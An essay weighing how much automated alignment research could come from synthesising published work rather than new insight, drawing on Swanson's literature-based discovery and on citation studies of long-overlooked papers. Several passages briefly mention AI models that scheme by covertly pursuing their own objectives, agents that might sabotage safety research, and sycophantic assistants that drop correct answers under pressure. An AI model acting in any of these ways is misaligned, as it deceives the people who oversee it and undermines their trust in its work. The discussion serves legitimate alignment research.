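# How much of automated alignment research could be literature synthesis rather than new insight

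## What the question asks, and how synthesis differs from insight

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Alignment concerns a system's motives, so an aligned system can still fail for lack of ability, as the news site Transformer explained in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), and it can help a user who wants to run a phishing scam. The leading AI companies plan to hand a growing share of this research to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little help. How much the agents could do depends partly on what the research consists of. A system that reads quickly and runs many experiments could do most of it if it is mostly finding published methods and fitting them together, but reading will not be enough if the research depends on ideas that nobody has yet had.

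Some alignment tasks have an outcome that anyone can count. For example, chatbots tend to be sycophantic, dropping a correct answer when the user states a different belief. A researcher can ask a model a few hundred factual questions, object to each correct answer, record how often the model gives way, and test whether a training method lowers that rate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, worked on ten failures that have public benchmarks of this sort, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

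Other tasks have no results that can be counted. Before a company deploys a powerful new model, somebody has to judge how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues an objective of its own. Nobody can test this directly by giving the model a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers need indirect evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes several sources: honesty tests, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then estimate how much this evidence bears on the real case. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

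Much alignment work lies between these extremes. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares it to ordinary experimental science, where there may be no single score but new data can still contradict an interpretation. He reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, such as attempts to define agency formally. The term describes how people check the work, not how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because experiments and mathematics could test it. A safety assessment might only combine existing evidence and still be very hard to check. So whether a task is measurable does not show whether it needs insight.

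### The plan to automate alignment research

The main motive for automating alignment research is speed. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. According to Transformer, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many were by 2025.

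Bowkis and colleagues sketch the plan in general terms, drawing on several earlier proposals. Agents first take over the experimental work of writing code, running experiments and building tests. People set the targets, choose the directions and combine the evidence into a verdict on the next model. If the verdict is good enough, that model joins the research and helps study its own successor. Over time, agents also begin to propose directions and invent the measures the field uses to judge its progress. Eventually they assemble the safety assessments too, and human researchers oversee the work roughly as a funding body does, by reading reports.

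The later part of this plan assumes that agents can produce new research paradigms. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. An agent that could only search and combine existing work might do very well in the early stage and then stall. People would at least know if the agents failed to find any alignment solution, and Bowkis and colleagues treat that failure separately from sabotage by the agents and from undetected errors.

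Parts of the plan are already under way. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind team working on automated alignment research. Anthropic has supported experiments with automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little or no human help.

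### What might be in short supply

One diagnosis of alignment research is that people have overlooked useful ideas already in print, or have never put them side by side. The information scientist Don Swanson, who found medical hypotheses by connecting published work, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that no one had yet drawn from the literature. The diagnosis seems plausible for alignment, a young field with few people and many neighbouring literatures.

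The rival diagnosis is that the needed ideas do not yet exist. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman systems, wrote in a statement quoted by Transformer, "We need new scientific and technical breakthroughs." They argued that current techniques rely on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. If they are right, wider reading helps only where somebody has published a method that does not assume people can reliably supervise the AI.

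Another possibility is that there are plenty of ideas but too little labour or judgement. Leike, now at Anthropic, gives some support for a labour shortage in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike reports that a modest set of training examples, prompts and synthetic data reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour in Claude models to essentially zero, and that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of alignment research time. Chen and colleagues also name researcher time as the bottleneck on measurable failures. But Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of a year's research on overseeing AI to them, and is unsure why. More labour of the same kind may not solve those tasks.

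The right diagnosis probably also depends on the goal. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested, but assumes that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will require more such advances.

Research judgement deserves its own category. It means deciding which question matters, what evidence would settle it and when to abandon an approach. It differs from originality, since a researcher with excellent judgement and no original ideas can do good work by picking the right existing method, and an inventive one can spend years on something that doesn't matter. Models seem to be improving at one part of this. According to gentic.news, which summarised an Anthropic essay, the best model beat the human choice of next step in research sessions 51% of the time in November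 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a problem, though. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that agents could make up for poor judgement by running a great many cheap experiments, which might move the bottleneck from having ideas to evaluating them.

### Four steps from finding an answer to inventing one

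An invented example shows the different kinds of work that people call "research". A company's coding assistant correctly points out a bug. The programmer replies that the code is fine, and the assistant apologises and agrees. The company asks an agent to stop the assistant from giving in when it is right.

*Retrieval* is finding a published result that already answers the question. For instance, an earlier paper might describe training examples that fixed this exact fault in a similar assistant, and the agent applies the method unchanged.

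*Adaptation* is applying a published method to a new case with small changes. Suppose the only published method covers general-knowledge questions. The agent rewrites its examples to be about code and adds some in which the programmer is right and the assistant should defer.

Now suppose the adapted recipe overcorrects, and the assistant sticks to its answer even when the programmer raises a valid objection. Psychologists who study police interviews have ways to score how much witnesses change their answers under pressure. The agent borrows their design. It asks the assistant each question neutrally, then pushes back without giving a reason, then presents real new evidence, and trains the assistant to change its answer only in the last case. If nobody had connected the two literatures before, this is *recombination*, which means joining published pieces for the first time.

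*New insight* is a concept, method or question that the answer needs and that nobody could assemble from published work. Suppose the assistant now passes every test but still gives way to pressure during projects that last for weeks. After a long investigation, the agent works out that the assistant never had a settled view of the code and instead produced a new one each time to fit the conversation so far. All the published methods assumed a stable belief and were designed to protect it. Nobody has published an account of what it would mean for such a system to hold a belief over weeks of work, or a way to measure that, and the agent now needs both.

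Literature synthesis here includes retrieval, adaptation and recombination. Including recombination is debatable. It can be counted as synthesis because all the ingredients are available to a machine that can read everything and try thousands of combinations. But someone had to notice that police interviews are relevant to coding assistants, and plenty of work that scientists admire as original consists of noticing such connections.

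The choice can change the answer a lot. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-generated research documents with earlier work. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a direct copy of an existing method), with 4 meaning a mix of two or three earlier works. The original authors confirmed that 14% of the documents were direct copies, and including confirmed mixtures raises the share to 24%. Yet the experts rated only 2 of the 50 completely novel, so counting every trace of earlier work could put the derivative share at 96%. All 50 documents were AI-generated, so these results don't show how human research would score.

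Chen and colleagues have AI judges give each method two novelty scores rather than drawing a single line. The first measures how much the method differs from earlier work. The second measures surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would have been to come up with it. The cure borrowed from police interviews might well score low on difference and high on surprise.

### Why a percentage is hard to measure

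Even with the steps fixed, "how much" could mean a share of tasks, hours or progress, and these shares can differ greatly.

The share of tasks that counts as synthesis depends on how finely the job is divided. The standard occupational database in the United States has entries for research scientists as vague as analysing problems to develop computer solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers such entries far too broad for following automation. Its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents an alternative by Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho that lists more than 60 tasks for frontier AI research alone.

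In mid-August 2026, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, which covers more than alignment. That was about three quarters of the total. But high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote, and people still set the priorities.

Synthesis's share of the progress can also differ from its share of the hours. Suppose that synthesis and routine engineering take 95% of a project's hours, and finding one new idea takes the other 5%. If agents made the 95% instantaneous, the project would finish in a twentieth of the time. But if the idea never came, the project would fail however fast the rest of it ran. The time span matters too. In an essay that The Decoder reported on, Anthropic says that paradigm shifts come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Synthesis could then account for nearly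 all the progress in an ordinary year but much less of it over a decade.

The available measures of output do not help much, because neither a count of code nor a survey of speed would separate borrowed ideas from new ones. The figures are also uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates from the same figure that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code is as good as it used to be; some colleagues at METR disagree. Staff surveys are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had cited in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

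Distinguishing synthesis from insight requires a search for earlier work, and a result can look new only because the search was shallow. The documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts marked as direct copies had all passed an automated originality check. In the system that generated most of the proposals, that check rejects only about 1%. Four of the 50 documents were showcase examples from an earlier study by Si and colleagues, in which experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi told their own experts to presume plagiarism and look for it, and those experts gave two of the four a 4 or a 5. They may also have made the opposite error, since people who look for earlier versions of an idea tend to find them, and the earlier authors who confirmed the matches had an interest in the credit. Still, a search can refute a claim of novelty but can't quite prove one,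 so counts of "new" results are more likely to be too high than too low.

No single study overcomes all these difficulties, but several kinds of evidence each help with some of them. Medical discoveries that people made by combining separate literatures prove that valuable conclusions can sit unnoticed in print, though not how many there are. Citation records show how long good work can go unread, but only for work that somebody eventually found. Laboratory tests of hypotheses that AI systems drew from published biology show whether such combinations hold up in experiments. Synthesis is easiest to separate from insight in mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong and people can look for it in older papers, but few alignment questions have answers that definite. Controlled trials can compare AI and human research ideas under the same conditions. The closest evidence comes from two experiments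 in which AARs worked on alignment itself and left records of their methods, which people can compare with the literature. Both experiments gave the agents a score to raise, so the results apply much more to problems like sycophancy than to judging whether a model is scheming. For that judgement, there is little evidence beyond the arguments of people in the field, who disagree.

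## Medical discoveries made by joining separate literatures

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers when they are cold or upset. In 1986 Don Swanson of the University of Chicago, who was not a physician, suggested in print that dietary fish oil might help them. He got the idea from reading two groups of papers that nobody seemed to have read together, without doing any experiments.

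In the first group, a few papers reported that patients with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood, and others dealt with platelet aggregation (the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot) and vascular reactivity (how readily blood vessels narrow). The second group contained evidence that eicosapentaenoic acid, one of the main fatty acids in fish oil, makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Together the papers implied that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, but none stated this.

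Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 core papers on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. He found that the two groups virtually never cited each other. Other papers did not cite them together either, and their index terms did not suggest a connection.

Eugene Garfield's *Linking literatures* (1994) describes how Swanson searched. Swanson noticed that "blood" was an important subheading in the index entries for Raynaud's, so he looked for things that change the blood in relevant ways, and fish oil stood out. He used a citation index to check that nobody had already linked fish oil to Raynaud's, then read both literatures closely to see whether the idea was medically defensible. Garfield founded the company that published the citation index, so he had a reason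 to promote this use of it.

A clinical test came within about two years. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which. The researchers exposed patients to water baths as cold as 10 °C and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, benefited. In 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

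In a 1989 letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for his general claim about the literature. This support is fairly weak because the trial was small, and although the researchers give a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9, a one-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.12. It is also unclear whether Swanson's paper prompted the trial. The researchers said they ran it because these fatty acids improve blood vessels' response to a shortage of blood, which they could have learned directly from the work on circulation.

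Some critics think doctors had already nearly made the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's. Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, list papers from the late 1970s onward that proposed fish oil for vascular disease. One from 1984 is titled "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease", and hospitals commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. Kostoff and colleagues therefore call the finding an incremental discovery at best and say poor indexing had hidden it.

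On that view, Swanson's idea was closer to adaptation than recombination, since it applied a known treatment to a related condition. But none of the earlier papers mentioned Raynaud's specifically, and because the treatment helps only one form of the syndrome, nobody could have assumed it would work. Either way, he needed no new concept, so the case counts as literature synthesis.

### Migraine, magnesium and five other cases

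*A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (Swanson, 1989) describes a larger case, drawn from 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium. With a few exceptions, the two groups of articles did not cite each other. Swanson matched findings from one group with findings from the other in eleven pairs. In one pair, migraine researchers thought that spreading depression, a disturbance of the brain's electrical activity, played a part in the early phase of a migraine, and magnesium researchers had found that magnesium can inhibit it. All eleven pairs fitted the hypothesis that a lack of magnesium helps cause migraine.

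*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) reports that more than 12 research groups later found that migraine patients either had low magnesium or responded well to supplements. This is better evidence than a single trial, although the paper doesn't report how many groups looked and found nothing.

They describe seven cases. Their abstract mentions later corroboration "in several cases", but they report it only for fish oil and magnesium. A third hypothesis, that the amino acid arginine might raise blood levels of the growth-related hormone somatomedin C, led medical researchers to propose a trial. The others were suggestions for research, such as whether a family of enzymes called phospholipases plays a role in sleep.

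Two of the seven concerned Alzheimer's disease, and in these the literatures already referred to each other. Some evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin protected against the disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it might make patients' cognitive problems worse. Apparently nobody had reported this, and they brought it to neuroscientists' attention. The method can also turn up reasons to be careful with a treatment that looks promising.

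### The ABC model

Researchers call this pattern the ABC model. A is the problem, C is a possible solution, and B is something that both literatures discuss. If one literature links A to B and the other links B to C, a reader of both can infer a connection between A and C. In the Raynaud's example, A is Raynaud's, B is blood viscosity, and C is fish oil. Swanson usually reversed the letters, using C for the disease.

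The model requires the two literatures to be *complementary*, meaning that together they yield useful information that neither yields alone. They must also be *noninteractive*, meaning that neither cites the other and no other papers cite them together. A shared term is not enough to make literatures complementary. If fish oil had made blood more viscous, the same words would have appeared in both groups of papers, but the sensible inference would have been that Raynaud's patients should avoid fish oil.

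The second condition is evidence that the conclusion is new but doesn't prove it, since somebody may have had the idea and never published it. Swanson and Smalheiser accept this because undiscovered public knowledge concerns the published record, not what people have privately thought.

Real chains can have more than one intermediate step. Henry Small and Eugene Garfield (1989), in a letter printed under the same title as Swanson's, suggested that papers about blood might form a third literature, so that A leads to one B, which leads to a second B, which leads to C. They acknowledged that this would multiply the number of hypotheses, but thought the diversity might be good.

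### How the search works

Literature-based discovery is the general name for methods that search published work for conclusions nobody has drawn. An *open* search starts with only a problem. The details vary between programs, but a typical search goes like this:

1. Choose A and retrieve the papers about it. Most medical studies use MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database.
2. List the terms in those papers. Discard common words, and keep terms that occur more often in papers on A than in the database as a whole. Rank these to get a list of B terms.
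3. Retrieve the papers on each leading B term and list the terms they contain. Keep only those of a useful kind, such as drugs or foods. These are the candidate C terms.
4. Remove every candidate that already appears in a paper with A.
5. Rank the rest. Swanson's rule was to count how many different B terms connect a candidate to A.
6. Have an expert read the papers behind the leading candidates, to see whether the findings really fit together and whether anybody has published the idea before.

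A *closed* search starts with both A and C, usually because somebody already suspects a link, and looks for B. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, retrieves the titles of papers on each topic and lists the words common to both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. It then shows the matching titles from both sets so that a person can look for an argument that connects them.

The difference matters for automation because in a closed search someone has already made the hardest guess, that the two topics are related. Jackson (2002), in *Supercomputing Detection of Swanson's Relationship Between Raynaud's Disease and Dietary Fish Oil*, tried to use computing power to remove the need for that guess. Jackson's program takes two topics, treats them as related, and searches from both for the links between them. A fast enough machine could repeat this for a great many pairs and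 pass on only those with unusually strong statistical ties, so nobody would need a hunch about any particular pair. Jackson recovered the fish-oil link this way, but presented the program as a filter and not as a substitute for a researcher's understanding.

### Why ranking is the hard part

An invented example shows how quickly the candidates multiply. Suppose a database holds a million papers, of which 100 are about a rare disease. Those papers yield 40 useful B terms, and each B term leads to 300 candidates, which makes 40 × 300 = 12,000 chains. Many chains end at the same candidate, so suppose there are 5,000 different candidates. If 500 of them already appear in print with the disease, 4,500 candidates remain.

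If an expert needs half a day to assess each candidate, the whole list would take about nine years. If five of the candidates are useful treatments and the expert assesses them in random order, the expert will find the first after about 750 candidates on average, or a year and a half of work. Allowing one more intermediate step, as Small and Garfield proposed, would raise the number of chains from 12,000 to 3.6 million.

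So the program has to rank the candidates, but the obvious way to rank them gives poor results. The table compares two of the 4,500 candidates, a little-studied plant extract and potassium. Its last three rows show how often each appears with one B term, blood viscosity, which occurs in 2,000 papers.

| | Plant extract | Potassium |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers that mention it | 500 | 10,000 |
| B terms it shares with the disease | 3 | 35 |
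| Papers expected to mention it with blood viscosity by chance | 1 | 20 |
| Papers that actually do | 20 | 22 |
| Actual number divided by expected number | 20 | 1.1 |

Potassium ranks far ahead by number of shared B terms, but only because people have studied it in connection with nearly everything. The extract appears with blood viscosity 20 times as often as expected by chance, which suggests that the two are related.

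Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, based a ranking on this idea. For two terms X and Y, the score is

P(X and Y) / (P(X) × P(Y)),

where P is the share of papers that mention the term or terms. A score of 1 means that the terms appear together as often as chance predicts. A chain from A to C gets the lower of its two scores, on the principle that it is only as strong as its weakest link, and Wren averages over all the B terms that A and C share. Suppose that two of the 100 papers on the disease mention blood viscosity. Chance predicts 0.2, so that link scores 10. The chain to the extract then scores 10 and the chain to potassium scores 1.1.

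Wren applied this to 12.9 million MEDLINE records and 112,805 terms for things like genes, drugs and diseases. Of some 6.4 billion possible pairs of terms, about 11 million appeared together in at least one record. Most of the remaining pairs were still connected indirectly, because a few terms link to almost everything ("blood" was in 17.5% of the records). Finding unpublished links was therefore trivial, and the difficulty was choosing among them.

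On 50 randomly chosen terms, Wren's method was much better than counting shared terms at placing informative known associations near the top. The comparison favoured the method somewhat, since Wren used the same kind of score to define what was informative. On Swanson's two famous cases, the method did worse than counting. Ranking by the number of shared terms put fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine, while the new score put them 1,512th and 458th. A researcher working down either list for Raynaud's would probably have given up long before reaching fish oil.

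### How researchers test these systems

Most developers test a program by checking whether it could have made Swanson's discovery. They give it only the papers published before then, enter "Raynaud's" and see where fish oil ranks in the results. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019) calls this by far the most common form of evaluation.

Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, were the first to replicate the fish-oil link, using statistics on how often words occur in full MEDLINE records. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, describes several later replications. The problem with replications is that everyone doing them knows the answer. Kostoff and colleagues point out that blood viscosity was not at the top of Gordon and Lindsay's list of intermediate terms, and that they could have pursued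 many others with as much reason. Gordon and Lindsay also found fish oil as one candidate among many, whereas Swanson had singled it out. The objection seems right to the extent that a person chose which intermediate term to pursue.

Filtering improves the results of programs that leave less to the user. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* searched papers from before 1986 and found 1,852 linking concepts for Raynaud's, with fish oil ranked 141st or 128th, depending on the ranking rule. A trained classifier and a filter for the type of concept then cut the linking concepts to 47 and moved fish oil up to 80th or 45th. That still left at least 44 other candidates above fish oil, which was already known to be the answer.

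Swanson's reasoning is harder to recover than the pair of terms he connected, because he drew on more than matching words. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) broke the argument for fish oil into 19 associations and recovered 14 of them semi-automatically. Cameron and colleagues had to add structured background knowledge where the papers left gaps, and they concluded that discovery systems need richer representations than the ABC model.

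Time-slicing is a larger test in which researchers pick a cutoff date, have the program predict links from earlier papers, and count how many appear in later ones. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) made predictions from papers up to the end of 2005 and compared them with 1,193,495 new pairs from 2006 to 2015. The usual measures are precision, the share of predictions that later appear, and recall, the share of later links that the program predicted. For instance, if 300 of a program's 10,000 predictions are among 6,000 links in later papers, its precision is 3% and its recall is 5%.

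The 9,700 predictions that did not appear are hard to interpret. Some would be wrong and others would be good ideas that nobody had tried, as Crichton, Baker and colleagues (2020) recognise in *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery*. The hits are ambiguous too. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) warn in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* that counting every new pair of terms in the same paper as a discovery makes the answer key noisy and favours programs that predict a lot. More seriously, time-slicing favours links that researchers were about to make anyway, while Swanson was looking for links they would miss.

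Experts can rate the candidates instead. Kostoff and colleagues accept a candidate only after checking the literature on the problem, the papers that cite the proposed solution and the patent record, and then asking a specialist whether the idea is new. This catches false claims of novelty much better than an automatic check, but it is slow and doesn't show that the idea is true. That requires an experiment, and biologists have since run experiments to test hypotheses from AI systems.

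### Criticisms and replies

Most systems are tested on the same few cases, so developers may end up tuning their programs to find fish oil and magnesium. Crichton and colleagues warn of this. *Literature-based discovery* (2023), a paper on evaluation methods, notes that the standard cases were products of literature-based discovery, so they may be unusually easy for such programs and may not resemble the connections that other scientists miss. Wren's results suggest that the danger is real, since the ranking that did better on 50 random terms did worse on the two standard ones.

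Developers have responded by building new tests. In *LION LBD*, Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018) searched leading journals for cancer discoveries that form a causal chain of three concepts, and started their test set from 50 candidates. This reduces the dependence on Swanson, but it selects for discoveries that fit the ABC model, so it can't show what share of all discoveries fit it.

Another complaint is that most of the links are worthless. The standard answer is to filter them, but Kostoff and colleagues think the usual filters also discard good candidates. Swanson ranked a substance higher if it acted on several features of a disease. In their hypothetical example, the best treatment for Raynaud's is three vitamins, one for blood viscosity, one for platelets and one for narrowed vessels. Swanson's rule would rank all three lower because each acts on only one feature. Kostoff and colleagues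 also object to favouring terms that are frequent in the intermediate literature, since specialists are most likely to have noticed the heavily studied connections already.

When Kostoff and colleagues dropped these filters, they found about 130 potential treatments for Raynaud's in the literature up to 1985, including agar-agar and guar gum. This required inspecting around 270,000 phrases by eye. The 130 are hypotheses that passed checks for novelty, so they are evidence of how many unpublished connections a careful search can find, but very little evidence of how many of the treatments work. Kostoff and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which gave them a reason to count generously.

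The most serious criticism is that the field has produced few confirmed discoveries. After two decades of such studies, Kostoff and colleagues knew of no major benefit from them, and they concluded that until recently most of the techniques had not generated discoveries. They blamed poor implementation and still thought the basic idea was sound. Swanson and Smalheiser could also reply that they meant to draw attention to unnoticed associations that might be worth investigating, not to offer links as proof. They thought recognising the meaningful associations required a high level of subject expertise.

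But the history of fish oil suggests that a lack of follow-up also held medicine back. About 15 years after the trial, Wren searched for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil and found only five. Three were about text mining, one was the trial itself, and the last found no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a particular blood disorder. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), a review of treatments for Raynaud's, found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids, which include those in fish oil. If doctors did so little to follow up the most celebrated hypothesis in the field, a list of 130 more would probably have run into the same lack of people, money or interest.

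### What medicine has that alignment may lack

These methods depend on an unusually well-organised literature. Indexers label MEDLINE papers with a controlled vocabulary, Medical Subject Headings, so a search can find papers on a disease even when they use different names for it. The Unified Medical Language System sorts more than a million biomedical concepts into 135 types, so a program can select drugs and ignore countries. Bekhuis notes that keyword methods would have difficulty with databases that lack a shared vocabulary.

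Alignment has no comparable index. Its results are scattered across conference papers, company reports and blog posts, and related findings may share no terms. A word like "deception" can also refer to a false answer in one experiment and a long-term strategy in another. Language models can recognize related findings despite differences in wording much better than the older programs could, so this may be the easiest gap to close. However, they can't make results comparable when the experiments measured different things.

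Medicine also has many findings that researchers can chain together. A result about blood viscosity in one group of patients is likely to be relevant to other patients, because human bodies work in much the same way and change little from decade to decade. An alignment result comes from a particular model with a particular training history, and developers replace their models every few months. If one team finds that a training method changes some internal feature of a model, and another finds that the same feature affects sycophancy in a different model, the inference from the training method to sycophancy is much weaker than the one from fish oil to Raynaud's.

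Alignment research has an advantage over medicine where benchmarks exist. An agent can try a hundred candidate methods against a sycophancy test in the time it takes to recruit patients for one trial, so ranking the candidates poorly wastes much less time. But this doesn't help with questions that have no benchmark, such as whether a model is scheming.

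## Citation records of overlooked work, in science and in alignment

Swanson and his successors looked for neglected connections one at a time, so their cases can't show how often science neglects useful work. Citation databases cover tens of millions of papers, and several groups have searched them for work that other researchers took decades to notice.

### Measuring delayed recognition

A typical paper's yearly citations peak within a few years and then fade. Some papers get almost none for decades and then suddenly become popular. Eugene Garfield called this delayed recognition, and later writers call the papers Sleeping Beauties. Early studies identified them with fixed rules, such as an average of at most one citation a year for a set period, so the number of cases depended heavily on the rule.

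Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that needs no such rule. They draw a straight line from a paper's citation count in its year of publication to its count in its best year, then add up how far the paper fell short of the line in each year along the way. The result is the beauty coefficient:

B = sum, from t = 0 to the best year, of (line in year t − citations in year t) / max(1, citations in year t)

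Dividing by the year's citations gives a shortfall less weight when the paper was already getting some citations, and the "max" avoids dividing by zero. An invented five-year record shows the calculation.

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Shortfall divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |

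The last row adds up to B = 11.5. The "awakening" is the year when the citation record is farthest from the line, here year 3. A paper would score zero if its citations grew steadily from 0 to 12 or if it was cited most in the year it came out. Long neglect produces much larger scores, so a paper with no citations in years 0 to 49 and 100 in year 50 would have a B of 2,450.

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences and, separately, for about 385,000 physics papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations rose sharply in 2002. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, also rose sharply in 2002. The scores decline smoothly, with no gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers, and Ke and colleagues conclude that Sleeping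 Beauties are far from exceptional.

That conclusion is easy to overstate. In their data, 99% of the papers scored below about 33. A paper with no citations for ten years and then eight in the next year would score 36, so roughly one paper in a hundred has a record that delayed. That is still more than 220,000 of the 22.4 million papers, but how many count as delayed depends on the cut-off. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the score leaves this choice to the user. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes delayed recognition as more or less rare. Garfield himself came to doubt it. In 2004 he and Wolfgang Glänzel examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

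*Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) reports that result and adds the case of Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition, which received only 10 citations from other researchers in its first 25 years. The 2004 paper that introduced the name "Sleeping Beauties" and revived the subject did not cite Garfield's paper. Mir and Ausloos also show that citation counts can be unreliable, since three databases gave 45, 93 and 205 citations for the same paper.

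Delayed connections between papers are more relevant to synthesis than delayed recognition of single papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* covers 1,196 pairs of papers that researchers began to cite together only after a long delay. The pairs scored from 34 to 1,679 on a version of B adapted to pairs. Most came from biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, followed by physics and computer science. So recombination can come late outside the medical topics that Swanson studied, although a joint citation doesn't prove that anyone combined the two papers' ideas.

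### Why researchers miss useful work

Specialisation probably explains much of this. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. For example, a 1977 study of friendships in a small group went nearly unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for their algorithms. As knowledge accumulates, researchers also need longer training to reach the frontier of even one field. *Pandora's Box* (2023), summarising a study of 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, mentions this burden as one possible reason growing output has not brought more innovation.

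But people can also overlook a paper because they have no use for it yet. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide has the second-highest score in the database. Its citations rose sharply in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene, a closely related material. A machine that had read everything in 1980 would have found the recipe without learning that anyone would want it. Cases like this make wider reading look more valuable than it is, because a new discovery ended the delay. Delays also happen inside a field. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) lists two of the best-known methods papers in modern statistics, on the lasso and on the false discovery rate, among those that statisticians were slow to cite.

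In large fields, attention also tends to stay on papers that are already famous. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields.

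Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers turn to familiar papers, and that new ideas arriving too fast crowd each other out. They find that a successful paper typically took nine years to climb into the top 0.1% in a small field, but less than a year in the largest fields. In a large field, a paper that doesn't catch on immediately has little chance to gain readers later, so the field could produce few Sleeping Beauties and still lose a lot of good work. They can't rule out other causes, although the effect of field size remains after they control for time.

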